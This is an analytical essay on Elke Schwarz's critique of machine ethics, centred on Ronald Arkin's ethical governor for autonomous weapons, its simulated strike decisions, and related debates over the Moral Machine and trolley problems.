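# Elke Schwarz's critique of machine ethics and ethical governors for weapons

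## How Arkin's ethical governor decides whether a weapon may fire

Elke Schwarz is a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, the author of *Death Machines* (2018) and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. She argues that nobody can program ethics into a weapon. She criticizes machine ethics, the project of building systems that follow or reason with moral principles, and especially Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor". Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his governor is a software component that checks a proposed lethal action against coded rules and then permits, changes or suppresses it. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) states that the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine.

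Arkin holds that engineers can design a weapon to comply with the laws of war, perhaps better than soldiers do under stress. Schwarz thinks this view misunderstands ethics, which she describes in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) as an open-ended practice rooted in relations between people. She also denies that the laws of war were meant as a checklist to complete or optimise. If she is right, even a governor that worked flawlessly would not make a weapon ethical.

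### The legal vocabulary

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on how parties to an armed conflict may use force. The Geneva Conventions are the most familiar part. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its forces may or must use force in a given mission. For example, an order not to fire outside a marked zone lapses when the mission ends, but the legal ban on attacking hospitals applies in every mission.

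Discrimination is the duty to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Military necessity, in law, limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Arkin's group uses "military necessity" more narrowly, to mean how much destroying a particular target matters to the mission. They express this as a number, which determines how much harm to civilians the software will allow.

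The design also borrows from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight. Under the doctrine of double effect, an attacker may carry out an attack that they foresee will kill civilians, so long as they do not intend those deaths and the harm is proportionate. The philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention" adds that the attacker must also try to reduce those deaths. The governor follows Walzer's stricter version, as Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012).

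### From a proposed shot to a permitted one

Arkin built the prototype governor with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan and published it in 2009. The US Army Research Office funded the work, and in his final report to that office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), Arkin described the aim as an artificial "conscience". The governor is a gate between the behavioural controller, a separate piece of software that proposes attacks, and the hardware that would carry them out. It is named after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine running within safe bounds.

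The formal condition is short. Let $P$ be the set of all responses open to the robot, and let $P_{l\text{-}unethical}$ be the set of lethal responses that break the rules. Every response $\rho$ that reaches the hardware must satisfy

$$\rho \notin P_{l\text{-}unethical}.$$

If the controller proposes a lethal response $\rho_{lethal\text{-}ij}$ (response $j$ in situation $i$) that lies in the forbidden set, the governor maps it onto the null response, $\varnothing$, and the weapon does not fire. The simulated aircraft continues its mission, while the planning software receives notice of the constraint that blocked the shot and can inform the human commander. A list of constraints has to specify which responses belong in the forbidden set, because the formula does not.

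Each constraint is a record of whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active for this mission, what it means in plain language, and its logical form. The protection of cultural property, for instance, has the form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so the prohibition applies if the software has identified the target and the target is near a landmark. Constraints from the laws of war are stored in a long-term memory that nobody can alter without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for the day are stored in a short-term memory.

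In Arkin's design, the sensors report each object as a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a class such as "combatant" and $\lambda$ is a measure of certainty. Someone sets a threshold $\tau$ for each class before the mission. If $\lambda$ is below $\tau$, the robot may not attack the object, but it may manoeuvre to get better evidence. The designers expected a probabilistic method for combining several sources of evidence into $\lambda$ but did not specify one. An "evidence generator" then merges the sensor data with maps and mission orders to produce logical assertions, such as that the target is in a kill zone or near a medical facility. The later steps treat these assertions as either true or false, so an identification that barely clears the threshold counts as much as a near-certain one.

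The algorithm first requires authorisation for lethal force, some military necessity, and a person who has assumed responsibility. It then checks the prohibitions and permits the attack only if none of them applies. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The governor then checks that at least one active rule of engagement obliges the robot to fire. The algorithm has no category for a strike that is lawful but optional, so the robot does not fire on a legitimate target that no order covers. This makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks without requiring them. How much stricter depends on the orders, which can be broad. One of the prototype's obligations reads "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

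The governor checks proportionality last, by searching for an acceptable combination of weapon and release position. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and considers each position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. It then estimates what the designers call "carnage" for each remaining position, a tally of structural damage and of casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces, and keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's military necessity, or if no lawful position exists, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, it suppresses the attack.

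The software uses a table to determine when collateral damage is too high. The designers rate military necessity from 1 to 5 and collateral damage as none, low, medium or high. For a target rated 1, the software permits no collateral damage. It permits low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. Since "high" is the top category, the table sets no upper limit for a target rated 5, although the prohibitions on striking hospitals and other protected sites still apply. The designers call the values purely hypothetical and give no argument for setting the limits where they did.

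### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers ran the prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator. In both published scenarios, an unmanned aircraft flies a hunter-killer mission with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. It may attack only inside two marked kill zones, where the targets have a necessity of 2. The designers set the controller to attack every enemy it identifies, so that there would be attacks for the governor to stop.

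In one run, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes a strike. The evidence generator asserts that the target is in the kill zone, that the software has identified it, that it is a "muster" (a gathering of troops) and that it is close to a cultural landmark, a category in which the designers included cemeteries. The last assertion triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, and the governor suppresses the strike. None of the assertions concerns mourners or burial, so the funeral itself plays no part in the decision. If the same soldiers had gathered around a grave in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied.

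In the harder case, a convoy of enemy vehicles is in the other kill zone, with a regional hospital a short way to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as such, and the order to engage convoys requires it, so the decision depends on whether the software can find an acceptable release position for the GBU-12. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital as violations of the law, and those that would damage the apartment building because the harm would exceed what the target's rating allows. It finds a position that spares both buildings but not the taxi, whose occupants may die. The governor permits the strike because the table allows low collateral damage at this level.

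The minimisation is narrower than it sounds, because the routine starts with the most powerful weapon and stops at the first one that has an acceptable release position. In the prototype's invented statistics, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and endangers them within 20 feet. Because the bomb passed, the routine did not test the missile, which might have spared the taxi but would probably have failed to destroy the convoy. Walzer's principle at least raises the question of whether an attacker who is serious about keeping civilian deaths down should accept that lower chance of success. The prototype resolves it in favour of the more powerful weapon because the routine tests that weapon first.

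### What the demonstration takes for granted

The governor's checks depend on the target having already been identified correctly. If it has been misidentified, even a governor with perfect rules will block the wrong strikes. The designers call accurate discrimination a major assumption of their research, and Arkin and colleagues conceded in 2012 that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected machines to eventually outperform people at it, thanks to faster processing, a wider range of sensors and data pooled from many vantage points. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that fighters in asymmetric wars may wear no uniform, and that a person or machine has to classify the case before any coded rule can apply to it.

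Arkin and colleagues also assumed that the laws of war and the rules of engagement state relatively clearly what they require and forbid, so they chose a fairly simple logic. They thought health care would need a richer one. Proportionality is much harder to state clearly than a ban on bombing hospitals, and to assess it the prototype compares an estimate of damage with a table that its designers made up. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) judged that no known ethical governor could perform the inference needed to tell whether a response is proportional.

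The evidence for the governor comes from two runs in simulation. Dennis and Fisher observe that the case studies supply the information about the target up front. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Park likewise notes that the argument starts from a hypothetical situation in which all the other necessary technology exists. The runs show that the software can carry out its algorithm on correct inputs, but they cannot provide an error rate for a battlefield because neither tests a mistaken identification. In a passage of his 2007 technical report that Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

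### After 2009

The governor was one of four components in Arkin's architecture. Park lists the others: a behavioural control that keeps the robot from generating unethical options, an adaptor that changes its behaviour after a bad outcome, and a "responsibility advisor" that ties each use of the weapon to a person. The 2012 paper restates the governor with small changes. The main algorithm now explicitly forbids engaging if the search fails to achieve proportionality. In addition to suppressing a forbidden response, the governor may now replace it with an acceptable alternative.

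That paper also explains the adaptor, which deals with strikes that turn out worse than the governor forecast. After each shot the robot estimates the actual damage and, where warranted, adds to a running score that the designers call guilt:

$$Guilt_{ij} = a_j(\beta_j - \theta_i).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is a weighted sum of friendly casualties, non-combatant casualties, non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's necessity allowed, and civilian property damage beyond that limit. The term $\theta_i$ is a threshold for the individual robot, and $a_j$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that may shrink as the mission becomes more important, so the same civilian deaths can produce less guilt. During a mission, the guilt score can only rise unless an operator overrides it. As it rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it loses all of them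 and can serve only in roles such as reconnaissance. In the simulated test, an unmanned helicopter forecasts no civilian casualties and drops a guided bomb, but ground forces then find two non-combatants dead. Arkin and colleagues set the weights arbitrarily and stress that the robot feels nothing.

*Governing Autonomies* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes a related idea in a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of combat aircraft and drones. The demonstrator's screen labels an object as a Russian air-defence vehicle with 83 per cent probability and shows a green tick beside the abbreviation for rules of engagement. The tick is advice to a human operator, whereas Arkin's governor would block the weapon itself.

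Arkin's group also adapted the governor for health care. Caregivers can misread people with Parkinson's disease who have lost control of their facial muscles. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2015), Shim and Arkin designed a robot that steps in when a session between patient and caregiver goes wrong. They replaced the constraints with if-then rules because this robot has to choose among several interventions, whereas the weapon only needed permission to fire. Four of the six rules prohibit yelling, foul language, interrupting and prolonged silence, and the other two require staying until the session ends and keeping everyone safe. The yelling rule applies when the patient's voice exceeds its own average by a set number of decibels for a set time. Shim and Arkin chose these six rules partly because a robot could detect violations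 reliably, and they put off subtler signals, such as a slight change of nuance in a sentence, until the technology improved. Shim recounts in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the group later put the system on a humanoid robot and evaluated it by showing videos of it to people aged 60 or older and interviewing them.

In a later project, *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), Chen, Surendran, Arkin and colleagues worked towards an architecture that switches between ethical theories instead of relying on a single set of rules. They asked 100 members of the public and 22 ethics experts whether a robot might deceive an older adult who is sorting pills, or let a child win at Connect Four. When the adult or the child was doing badly, answers under most of the theories were significantly stricter about deception over the pills than over the game. The term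 "ethical governor" is also now used for robots that are not weapons. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes one for robots that handle objects, combining a continuous estimate of risk with the symbolic check of rules.

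## Schwarz's argument that coded rules are not ethics

Schwarz's case against the governor began as a political argument, which she developed in her doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics and then in *Death Machines* (paperback 2019). In the book, she aims to show that biological and technological ideas already limit how people think about the ethics of war. In 2021 she used the argument to criticize Arkin's design.

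### From the management of life to the programmed weapon

Schwarz's argument starts from Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote *The Human Condition* (1958). As Joanna Frew summarises it in Drone Wars' *Book Review*, politics in Arendt's sense requires room for uncertainty and risk because it takes place among people who differ, and modern societies gave up that room in favour of managing their own survival efficiently. Schwarz links this to biopolitics, a term associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault that means politics as the management and protection of biological life. *The biopolitical condition*, Schwarz's 2013 thesis, describes a double movement in which biological life becomes a political matter and politics becomes a matter of looking after biological life.

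If the state's task is to keep society healthy, an enemy resembles a disease and killing him resembles treatment. Frew reports that Schwarz draws on the language of past US administrations, such as "rooting out the cancer of terror" and the "surgical precision" of new weapons. Schwarz (2016), in *Prescription drones*, had already argued that this medical language shapes and narrows what people count as ethical killing. According to Archambault's (2019) *Book Review* in *International Affairs*, *Death Machines* argues that people consequently stop asking whether they can justify a killing and ask how to kill better.

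Schwarz uses "Ethics as technics", the title of one of her chapters, to name ethics reduced to a technical procedure with inputs and a correct output. According to Archambault, ethics becomes a code that people must follow whatever the results, and military planners use computer programs to estimate casualties and acceptable levels of risk. He says this leaves out harms that are hard to calculate, such as psychological injury, lost limbs and other non-fatal wounds, the effect of drones overhead on social life, and the destruction of symbolic property.

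In "All hail our robot overlords", Schwarz argues that people would hand such a procedure to a machine because they come to see themselves as fallible and the machine as tireless and precise. Frew says Schwarz's main example is the signature strike, in which a drone crew attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, often without knowing who they are. The autonomous weapon completes the process because its ethics is literally code, in Archambault's words "a succession of commands which a machine follows".

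This is an interpretation of history, and some parts are more relevant to the governor than others. The medical metaphors are evidence of how officials talked about drone strikes, but not of how roboticists in Georgia reasoned. The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it works, so a governor that originated in a flawed view of politics could still stop a strike on a hospital.

Schwarz's claim about the missing question applies better to the governor. In the convoy run, the software received the authorisation, the necessity rating and the order to engage as inputs, and it computed nothing about whether anyone ought to be bombing convoys there. But just war theory has long separated the decision to go to war from conduct within it, and armies do not ask a rifleman to make that decision either. Schwarz's complaint therefore applies to a way of thinking much older than the governor.

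Archambault admires the reading of Arendt, which takes up more than half the book, but finds the treatment of weapons frustrating. Schwarz gets to them late, offers few specifics, and moves between remotely piloted drones, robots working alongside soldiers and fully autonomous weapons. He grants that this is consistent with her view, since she thinks that debating the ethics of each type separately already accepts that people are biological specimens to manage. But the weapons differ in how much people control each attack. A drone crew can decline a shot, and analysts and commanders make choices in a signature strike. Arkin designed the governor for a weapon that may attack without any of them confirming the shot, so evidence about drone crews cannot show what coded rules would do there.

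### The attack on the governor

In *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (2021), Schwarz applies the argument to an interface that Arkin and Ulam designed in 2012 to show an operator what the governor has decided. It displays whether permission to fire is granted or denied, and a "More Info" tab gives the reason, for instance that the rules prohibit damaging cultural property. Schwarz calls the governor's output a recommendation, but a refusal is more binding than that, since overriding it requires two operators to act together and enter a key.

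Schwarz's main objection is that the governor's principles are only the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Ethics informs both, she writes, but "can hardly be reduced to these principles". She counts rules as part of military ethics, but argues that applying them is not enough for moral agency, which is the capacity to judge right and wrong, act on that judgment and take responsibility for it. In her account, an ethical question may have no correct answer, only better and worse decisions, and someone must take responsibility for the decision made.

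She adds three mistakes that the system could not flag. It might treat a combatant who is laying down arms as a legitimate target, mistake a turtle for a rifle, or use a collateral damage limit that is too high. She also objects to the word "constraint" in the 2012 paper *Overriding Ethical Constraints in Lethal Autonomous Systems*, because calling ethics a constraint makes it an obstacle for engineers to deal with.

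Some of these objections are about perception and others are about rules. One way to separate them is to imagine that the sensors classify every object correctly with full certainty ($\lambda = 1$), and that every assertion the evidence generator produces is true and complete. Better engineering could in principle answer any objection that disappears under these assumptions. The other objections would apply to the governor however good its sensors became.

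### What perfect sensors would fix

The disarming combatant is mainly a problem of perception, because with perfect sensors and the right prohibition the weapon would hold its fire. The algorithm has a branch for targets who have surrendered or are wounded, and the governor recomputes its evidence each time the controller proposes an action, so it need not rely on an old report. But the algorithm reaches that branch only after a prohibition has already denied permission to fire. A man still classed as a combatant is therefore safe only if the rules include an active ban on attacking people who surrender and the evidence generator registers that he is surrendering. If it registers only an enemy in the kill zone, the algorithm never reaches the branch.

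Until then, the certainty threshold stops an attack only when the target's identification is doubtful, and Schwarz is right that the governor cannot flag a wrong identification reported with high confidence. A human reviewer who received only the same report could not flag it either, but one with a live view of the scene might.

The turtle example comes from a 2018 news story about hackers who got an image classifier to consistently mistake a turtle for a rifle. Because they deceived it deliberately, the case does not measure how often machines make ordinary mistakes. It is also dated. Classifiers of that period typically chose one label from a fixed list, while current general-purpose models can answer questions about a whole scene, including what the people in it are holding and doing. Their success with clear photographs is still weak evidence of how they would handle a figure seen from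 the air through smoke. Deliberate deception is also harder to dismiss than ordinary error, because researchers kept finding inputs that mislead newer models, and an enemy has good reason to look for them.

### What would remain

Even with perfect sensors and a perfect forecast of how many civilians each bomb would kill, the governor would still compare that number with the damage limit in its designers' table. If the table allowed too many deaths, the governor would allow too many every time while working exactly as designed, because no step in the algorithm tests the table. Arkin's adaptor, which restricts the robot's weapons after strikes that turn out worse than forecast, would not revise a limit that was too high from the start.

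Arkin could reply that people should set such limits and take responsibility for them. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means that somebody made the ethical judgment when filling in the table, and the governor only carries it out.

The objection that calculation leaves things out would also survive, at least in part. The governor's "carnage" figure covers casualties and structural damage, so it omits trauma and the effect of living under drones. The governor protects symbolic property better than Archambault's list suggests, since the ban on striking cultural property stopped the attack on the cemetery. Engineers could fix any single omission by adding further prohibitions and variables.

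Schwarz's deeper claim is that ethical situations are plural and "rarely finite", so any list of rules will leave something out. A designer can add a rule about funerals, for example, only after thinking of funerals. This is a strong argument against treating any such list as complete. It is a weaker argument against using the governor as one safeguard among several, because a missing prohibition leaves the weapon no more dangerous than it would be without a governor.

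Schwarz's objection to the word "constraint" is her least convincing. In mathematics, a constraint is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. The designers treat the prohibitions as inviolable for the software, so it may not bomb a hospital, however large the military gain. Moral philosophers use the word in much the same way, for prohibitions on acts that are wrong even in a good cause.

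The governor's architecture supports Schwarz's argument better than its vocabulary does. When a rule excludes one release position, the software looks for another, and two operators can override a refusal. In the convoy run, the rules did function as obstacles on the way to a strike, since the search ended in one that put the people in the taxi at risk.

### Whether Arkin promised more than compliance with the law

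One reply on Arkin's behalf is that he offered only legal compliance, not moral wisdom, so he can agree with Schwarz that law is not ethics. Many of his statements fit this reading. In an article for The World written before his 2009 book came out, he said that robot weapons should be "suitably restrained according to international law" and accepted that public discussion might lead to an outright ban. In the technical report that Schneier excerpted, he hoped to reduce civilian casualties in line with the Geneva Conventions and the just war tradition. His chapter in *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017), describes autonomy as no more than delegating decisions to a machine that a person has programmed in advance. He adds that such systems are unlikely to be moral agents "anytime soon".

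Arkin, however, called the component an "ethical" governor, and the publisher's abstract of *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* describes the book as a study of how to produce an "artificial conscience". In the UNODA chapter, he treats just war theory as the agreed basis for ethical behaviour on the battlefield and suggests that robots might monitor the ethical conduct of human soldiers and report infractions. The software can only apply rules, whereas a person's conscience can also object to them. Much of Schwarz's objection would no longer apply if Arkin had called the component a legal governor.

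Even the modest claim runs into a difficulty that Arkin himself describes. In the same chapter, he lists widely acknowledged problems for machine ethics: moral rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, the actions they call for are vague, and they conflict in particular cases. He also mentions the dispute over which ethical framework to use, which he answers for war by pointing to just war theory. That choice settles which rules to encode but does not make "excessive" civilian harm any more precise, so proportionality calls for judgment even from someone who wants only to obey the law. Schwarz's argument is therefore strongest against the proportionality table and weakest against the flat ban on attacking hospitals.

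Another reply is that soldiers follow rules too. Arkin says that a fighter, robot or human, must obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, whether learned in training or encoded. This is a fair point, since no army wants each soldier to work out the ethics of war under fire.

The difference appears when the rules permit a killing that a decent person might not carry out. Enemy soldiers around a grave in an open field are generally lawful targets. A soldier who sees the burial might hold fire or ask the commander to reconsider, but the governor allows the strike if an active order covers gatherings of troops and the other checks are passed. Soldiers can also use this freedom to break the rules, which is why Arkin wanted a governor.

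### Matthias on the governor as a metaphor

Andreas Matthias reached a similar conclusion seven years before *Death Machines*. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that comparing an ethical governor to a steam engine's governor is dangerously misleading. His abstract doesn't draw on any theory of biopolitics. Matthias's earlier paper, *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), gave a name to situations in which a machine causes a wrong for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

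Matthias's most distinctive objection is that an ethical governor may work against the interests of the army that installs it. A steam engine's governor serves the owner, who wants the engine to run at a safe speed, but a governor that blocks attacks may get in the way of an army that wants to win. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

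The published design gives him some support. The military writes the rules of engagement, and somebody also has to choose the thresholds and necessity ratings. The two-key protection on the laws of war guards against one person tampering with them, but not against an institution that wants looser limits. "Impossible" still seems too strong, because an army that fears prosecution or wants to obey the law has a reason to leave the governor unchanged. A safer conclusion is that the governor restrains its owner about as much as the owner wishes. Schwarz barely addresses this problem in her 2021 discussion of the design.

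Matthias also objects that the metaphor presents morality as a feedback loop, which corrects behaviour whenever it departs from some reference action. This objection fits the name "governor" better than it fits Arkin's software, because his governor blocks forbidden actions in advance and only the adaptor resembles feedback. But Matthias also argues that such a model leaves out conscience and dissent, and this is true of both components, since the governor can overrule the controller but no part of the system can reject a rule.

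He comes closest to Schwarz when he objects that the design mixes up laws, just war principles, rules of engagement and moral rules. She similarly complains that there is more to ethics than law and orders. He also raises a concern about democracy, that engineers who build "moral" controllers may end up regulating ethical questions on the battlefield ad hoc, away from public scrutiny. For example, the values in the proportionality table were hypothetical, but any working version would need real ones, and these would amount to a policy on how many civilians may die for a given target.

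### From the governor to "responsible AI"

Schwarz's later work examines the language of military policy rather than one piece of software. In 2025 she warned that the erosion of ethics in war might foreshadow a wider decline of ethical thinking in public life. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs on 28 September 2026, she observes that scholars have written about the responsibility gap for years without closing it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to "responsibility by design" and to requirements for each stage of an AI system's life. She calls these initiatives important but says they largely amount to compliance with international humanitarian law and other legal requirements.

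In 2021 Schwarz objected that engineers had substituted law for ethics. She now adds that law is itself technical in character, which is why it combines so easily with engineering requirements. She argues that because not everything lawful is ethical, a label as flexible as "responsible AI" can strip ethical thought of substance while seeming to promote it.

Schwarz contrasts this with an older sense of responsibility. She traces the word to the Latin *re* (again) and *spondere* (to pledge), and derives from it the idea of answering to another person. On this view, responsibility is a relation in which the people affected by force count as human beings, not data points. The etymology proves little by itself, because the meanings of words change. But the substantive claim, that a record of a system passing its legal checks is not an answer to the family of someone it killed, does not depend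 on the etymology.

*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US Defense Department's Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, also separates following rules from exercising judgment. It argues that ethical conduct in war "cannot be reduced to technical compliance", and that a commander's options all involve harms that leave what it calls "moral residue". A reader can therefore accept that a compliant system can leave a moral question open without sharing Schwarz's reading of Arendt.

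Schwarz proposes asking whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of asking what would make instruments of violence legally compliant. A lawyer can approach the legal question by checking a weapon against a legal text, but Schwarz's question can't be answered by inspecting a single weapon because it depends on what many governments do with many weapons over years. A governor that prevented every unlawful strike might still make leaders more willing to use force, an effect its code would not detect.

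## Schwarz's argument against treating ethics as optimisation

After the prohibitions, what remained of the convoy run was a minimisation. For a given weapon $w$, let $X_w$ be the set of release positions that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. Let $C(x)$ be the estimated damage from position $x$, and $L(n)$ the damage that the designers' table allows for a target of necessity $n$. In simplified form, the software finds

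$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X_w} C(x)$$

and permits the strike if $C(x^*) \le L(n)$. Schwarz's second argument is that a procedure like this is not moral judgment, even if it finds the true minimum every time.

Part of Schwarz's objection, as she wrote in 2021, is that someone has always stipulated the "good" end in such a framework before the reasoning starts. In the taxi case, the software minimises damage under a limit that it cannot evaluate.

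The options are also fixed. The routine searches over weapons and positions but not times, so it cannot account for the possibility that the taxi might soon drive away. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* describes an American drone crew in Afghanistan who, in early 2015, were tracking a senior terrorist facilitator as he walked with a boy, apparently his son. They waited to fire until the man was alone. A programmer could add time to the governor's search, but would first have to notice that waiting might matter.

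Schwarz also argues that calculations leave out suffering that can't be counted, and that this suffering can feed grievances that prolong a war. She draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who was writing about computers in the 1950s, for the idea that a computer can process only what people can turn into data. An estimate of civilian casualties from the Afghan strike would be zero, although the boy had probably just lost his father.

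An engineer could respond by adding the missing term for grievance to $C(x)$, and a crude estimate might be better than none. But somebody would have to decide how to weigh grievance against deaths, because the software cannot find that weighting by minimising anything. The new term therefore adds another judgment that the calculation cannot examine.

### The Moral Machine

Schwarz's main example of ethics by optimisation is the Moral Machine, a civilian project that researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched in June 2016. It is an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. Players see the outcomes of staying on course and of swerving, and click on the one they prefer. Each outcome kills one group of up to five characters and spares another.

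*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes sessions of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the software draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six comparisons: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The dilemmas also vary in whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

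The team collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each of the nine factors changed the probability that players would spare a character, averaged over the other features of the scene. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. Players also strongly preferred sparing humans over animals and saving more lives. Weaker but clear effects favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Some preferences varied in strength by region, such as the preference for the young, which was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

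Awad and colleagues offered the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for discussing a universal machine ethics. They warned that their players had selected themselves, and that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy. They noted that a German ethics commission had rejected any distinction by age, though most players favoured one, and they did not insist that the commission was wrong. But they also hoped that communities would decide what is right and make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

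In 2021, Schwarz acknowledged that the team claimed only to study public opinion. She worried that others would mistake a crowdsourced preference for ethical deliberation and build it into cars or weapons. Ethics would then be reduced to prudence, a way of avoiding unpopular outcomes. Her 2025 essay omits the acknowledgement and describes the project as a search for the most agreeable principles, so that cars can make the "right" kill decision. This description is harsh given the paper's many caveats, but the team's hope for machines that unerringly follow preferences gives it some basis.

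The game's results support Schwarz's argument better than the warning about misuse does. Few players would defend sparing someone for being an executive, but they did not have to give a reason. Deliberation involves giving reasons and sometimes changing one's mind when they turn out to be bad. A record of clicks does not show which preferences would survive deliberation.

### What Foot wanted from the trolley problem

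People often describe the Moral Machine as a modern trolley problem. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original in a 1967 paper on abortion and the doctrine of double effect. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. In both cases one person dies instead of several, yet most people accept steering the tram and reject the execution, and Foot wanted to explain why. Later philosophers wrote versions in which a bystander controls a switch, or someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

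Schwarz (2021) argues that the game misses the purpose of Foot's puzzle. In her view, the puzzle prompts people to examine their intuitions and to compare a utilitarian view, which judges acts by their total consequences, with a deontological one, which holds that some acts are wrong even when the total is better. It was not meant as a way to collect data on which deaths the public would accept. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) similarly objects that researchers misapply philosophical thought experiments when they use trolley-style dilemmas to validate decision-making algorithms.

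By 2025 Schwarz had become more critical of the trolley problem itself. In *On the new demise of ethics*, she grants that Foot did not intend it to be used formulaically, but calls it and its variations "early iterations of algorithmic rationality". Each variation changes one variable to see whether the verdict changes. One adds a lever, for example, and another adds a tractor that would save the five but crush a bystander. She observes that a piece of technology always makes the difference, and that philosophers almost never discuss how it shapes the choice.

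This criticism of trolley cases goes too far. Changing one feature at a time can isolate a moral principle, much as a controlled experiment isolates a cause, and nobody has to act on the result without further judgment. Trolley cases are also good evidence for Schwarz's view that ethics cannot be reduced to minimising deaths. Both of Foot's cases offer a choice between fewer deaths and more, yet people judge them differently, which shows that they care about something besides the number of dead.

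### Philosophers who calculate

Schwarz uses "algorithmic ethics" to mean moral reasoning treated as calculation over fixed variables, whether a machine or a person does the reasoning, so her critique also covers human theorists. In *Technology and moral vacuums in just war theorising* (2018), she argues that technology sets the parameters within which theorists think about war, and that deferring to it too much reduces combatants and civilians to data points. She wants just war theory to restrict harm to civilians as far as possible. She returned to the trolley problem and weapons in "Trolleyology: Algorithmic Ethics for Killer Robots", her 2024 chapter in the *Handbook on the ethics of artificial intelligence*.

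The 2025 essay extends the charge to Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the late twentieth century, whose applied ethics she considers thoroughly informed by game theory and expected utility. The expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,u(s),$$

the value $u$ of each possible outcome $s$, weighted by its probability. The theory recommends the act with the highest total. Schwarz argues that Cold War deterrence theory relied on the same kind of reasoning. It assumed rational actors and fairly predictable consequences, and it overlooked the fact that the whole approach rested on a threat to annihilate civilisation. The formula helps to show what bothers her. A strategist can give annihilation an enormous negative value and still recommend the threat if the probability is small enough. Whether anyone may make such a threat at all is a question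 that neither $p$ nor $u$ answers.

Her most detailed treatment is "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that examines several recent defences of autonomous weapons. The philosopher Erich Riesen argued in 2022 that whoever orders a person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that spare that person lethal, moral and psychological risk. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. He concludes that using autonomous weapons may be a duty. Schwarz replies that he leaves "justice" and "worse" indeterminate but clearly prioritises the safety of one's own personnel.

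In 2022, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar argued that armies ought to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, because only beings with a conscience risk trauma when ordered to kill, and minimising the trauma of war is an ethical imperative. In Schwarz's reading, they treat the effect of killing on the killer as the moral problem and overlook the person killed. She makes the same complaint about Duncan MacIntosh, who sees it as an advantage that a machine without a conscience can spare a commander the burden of deciding whom to kill.

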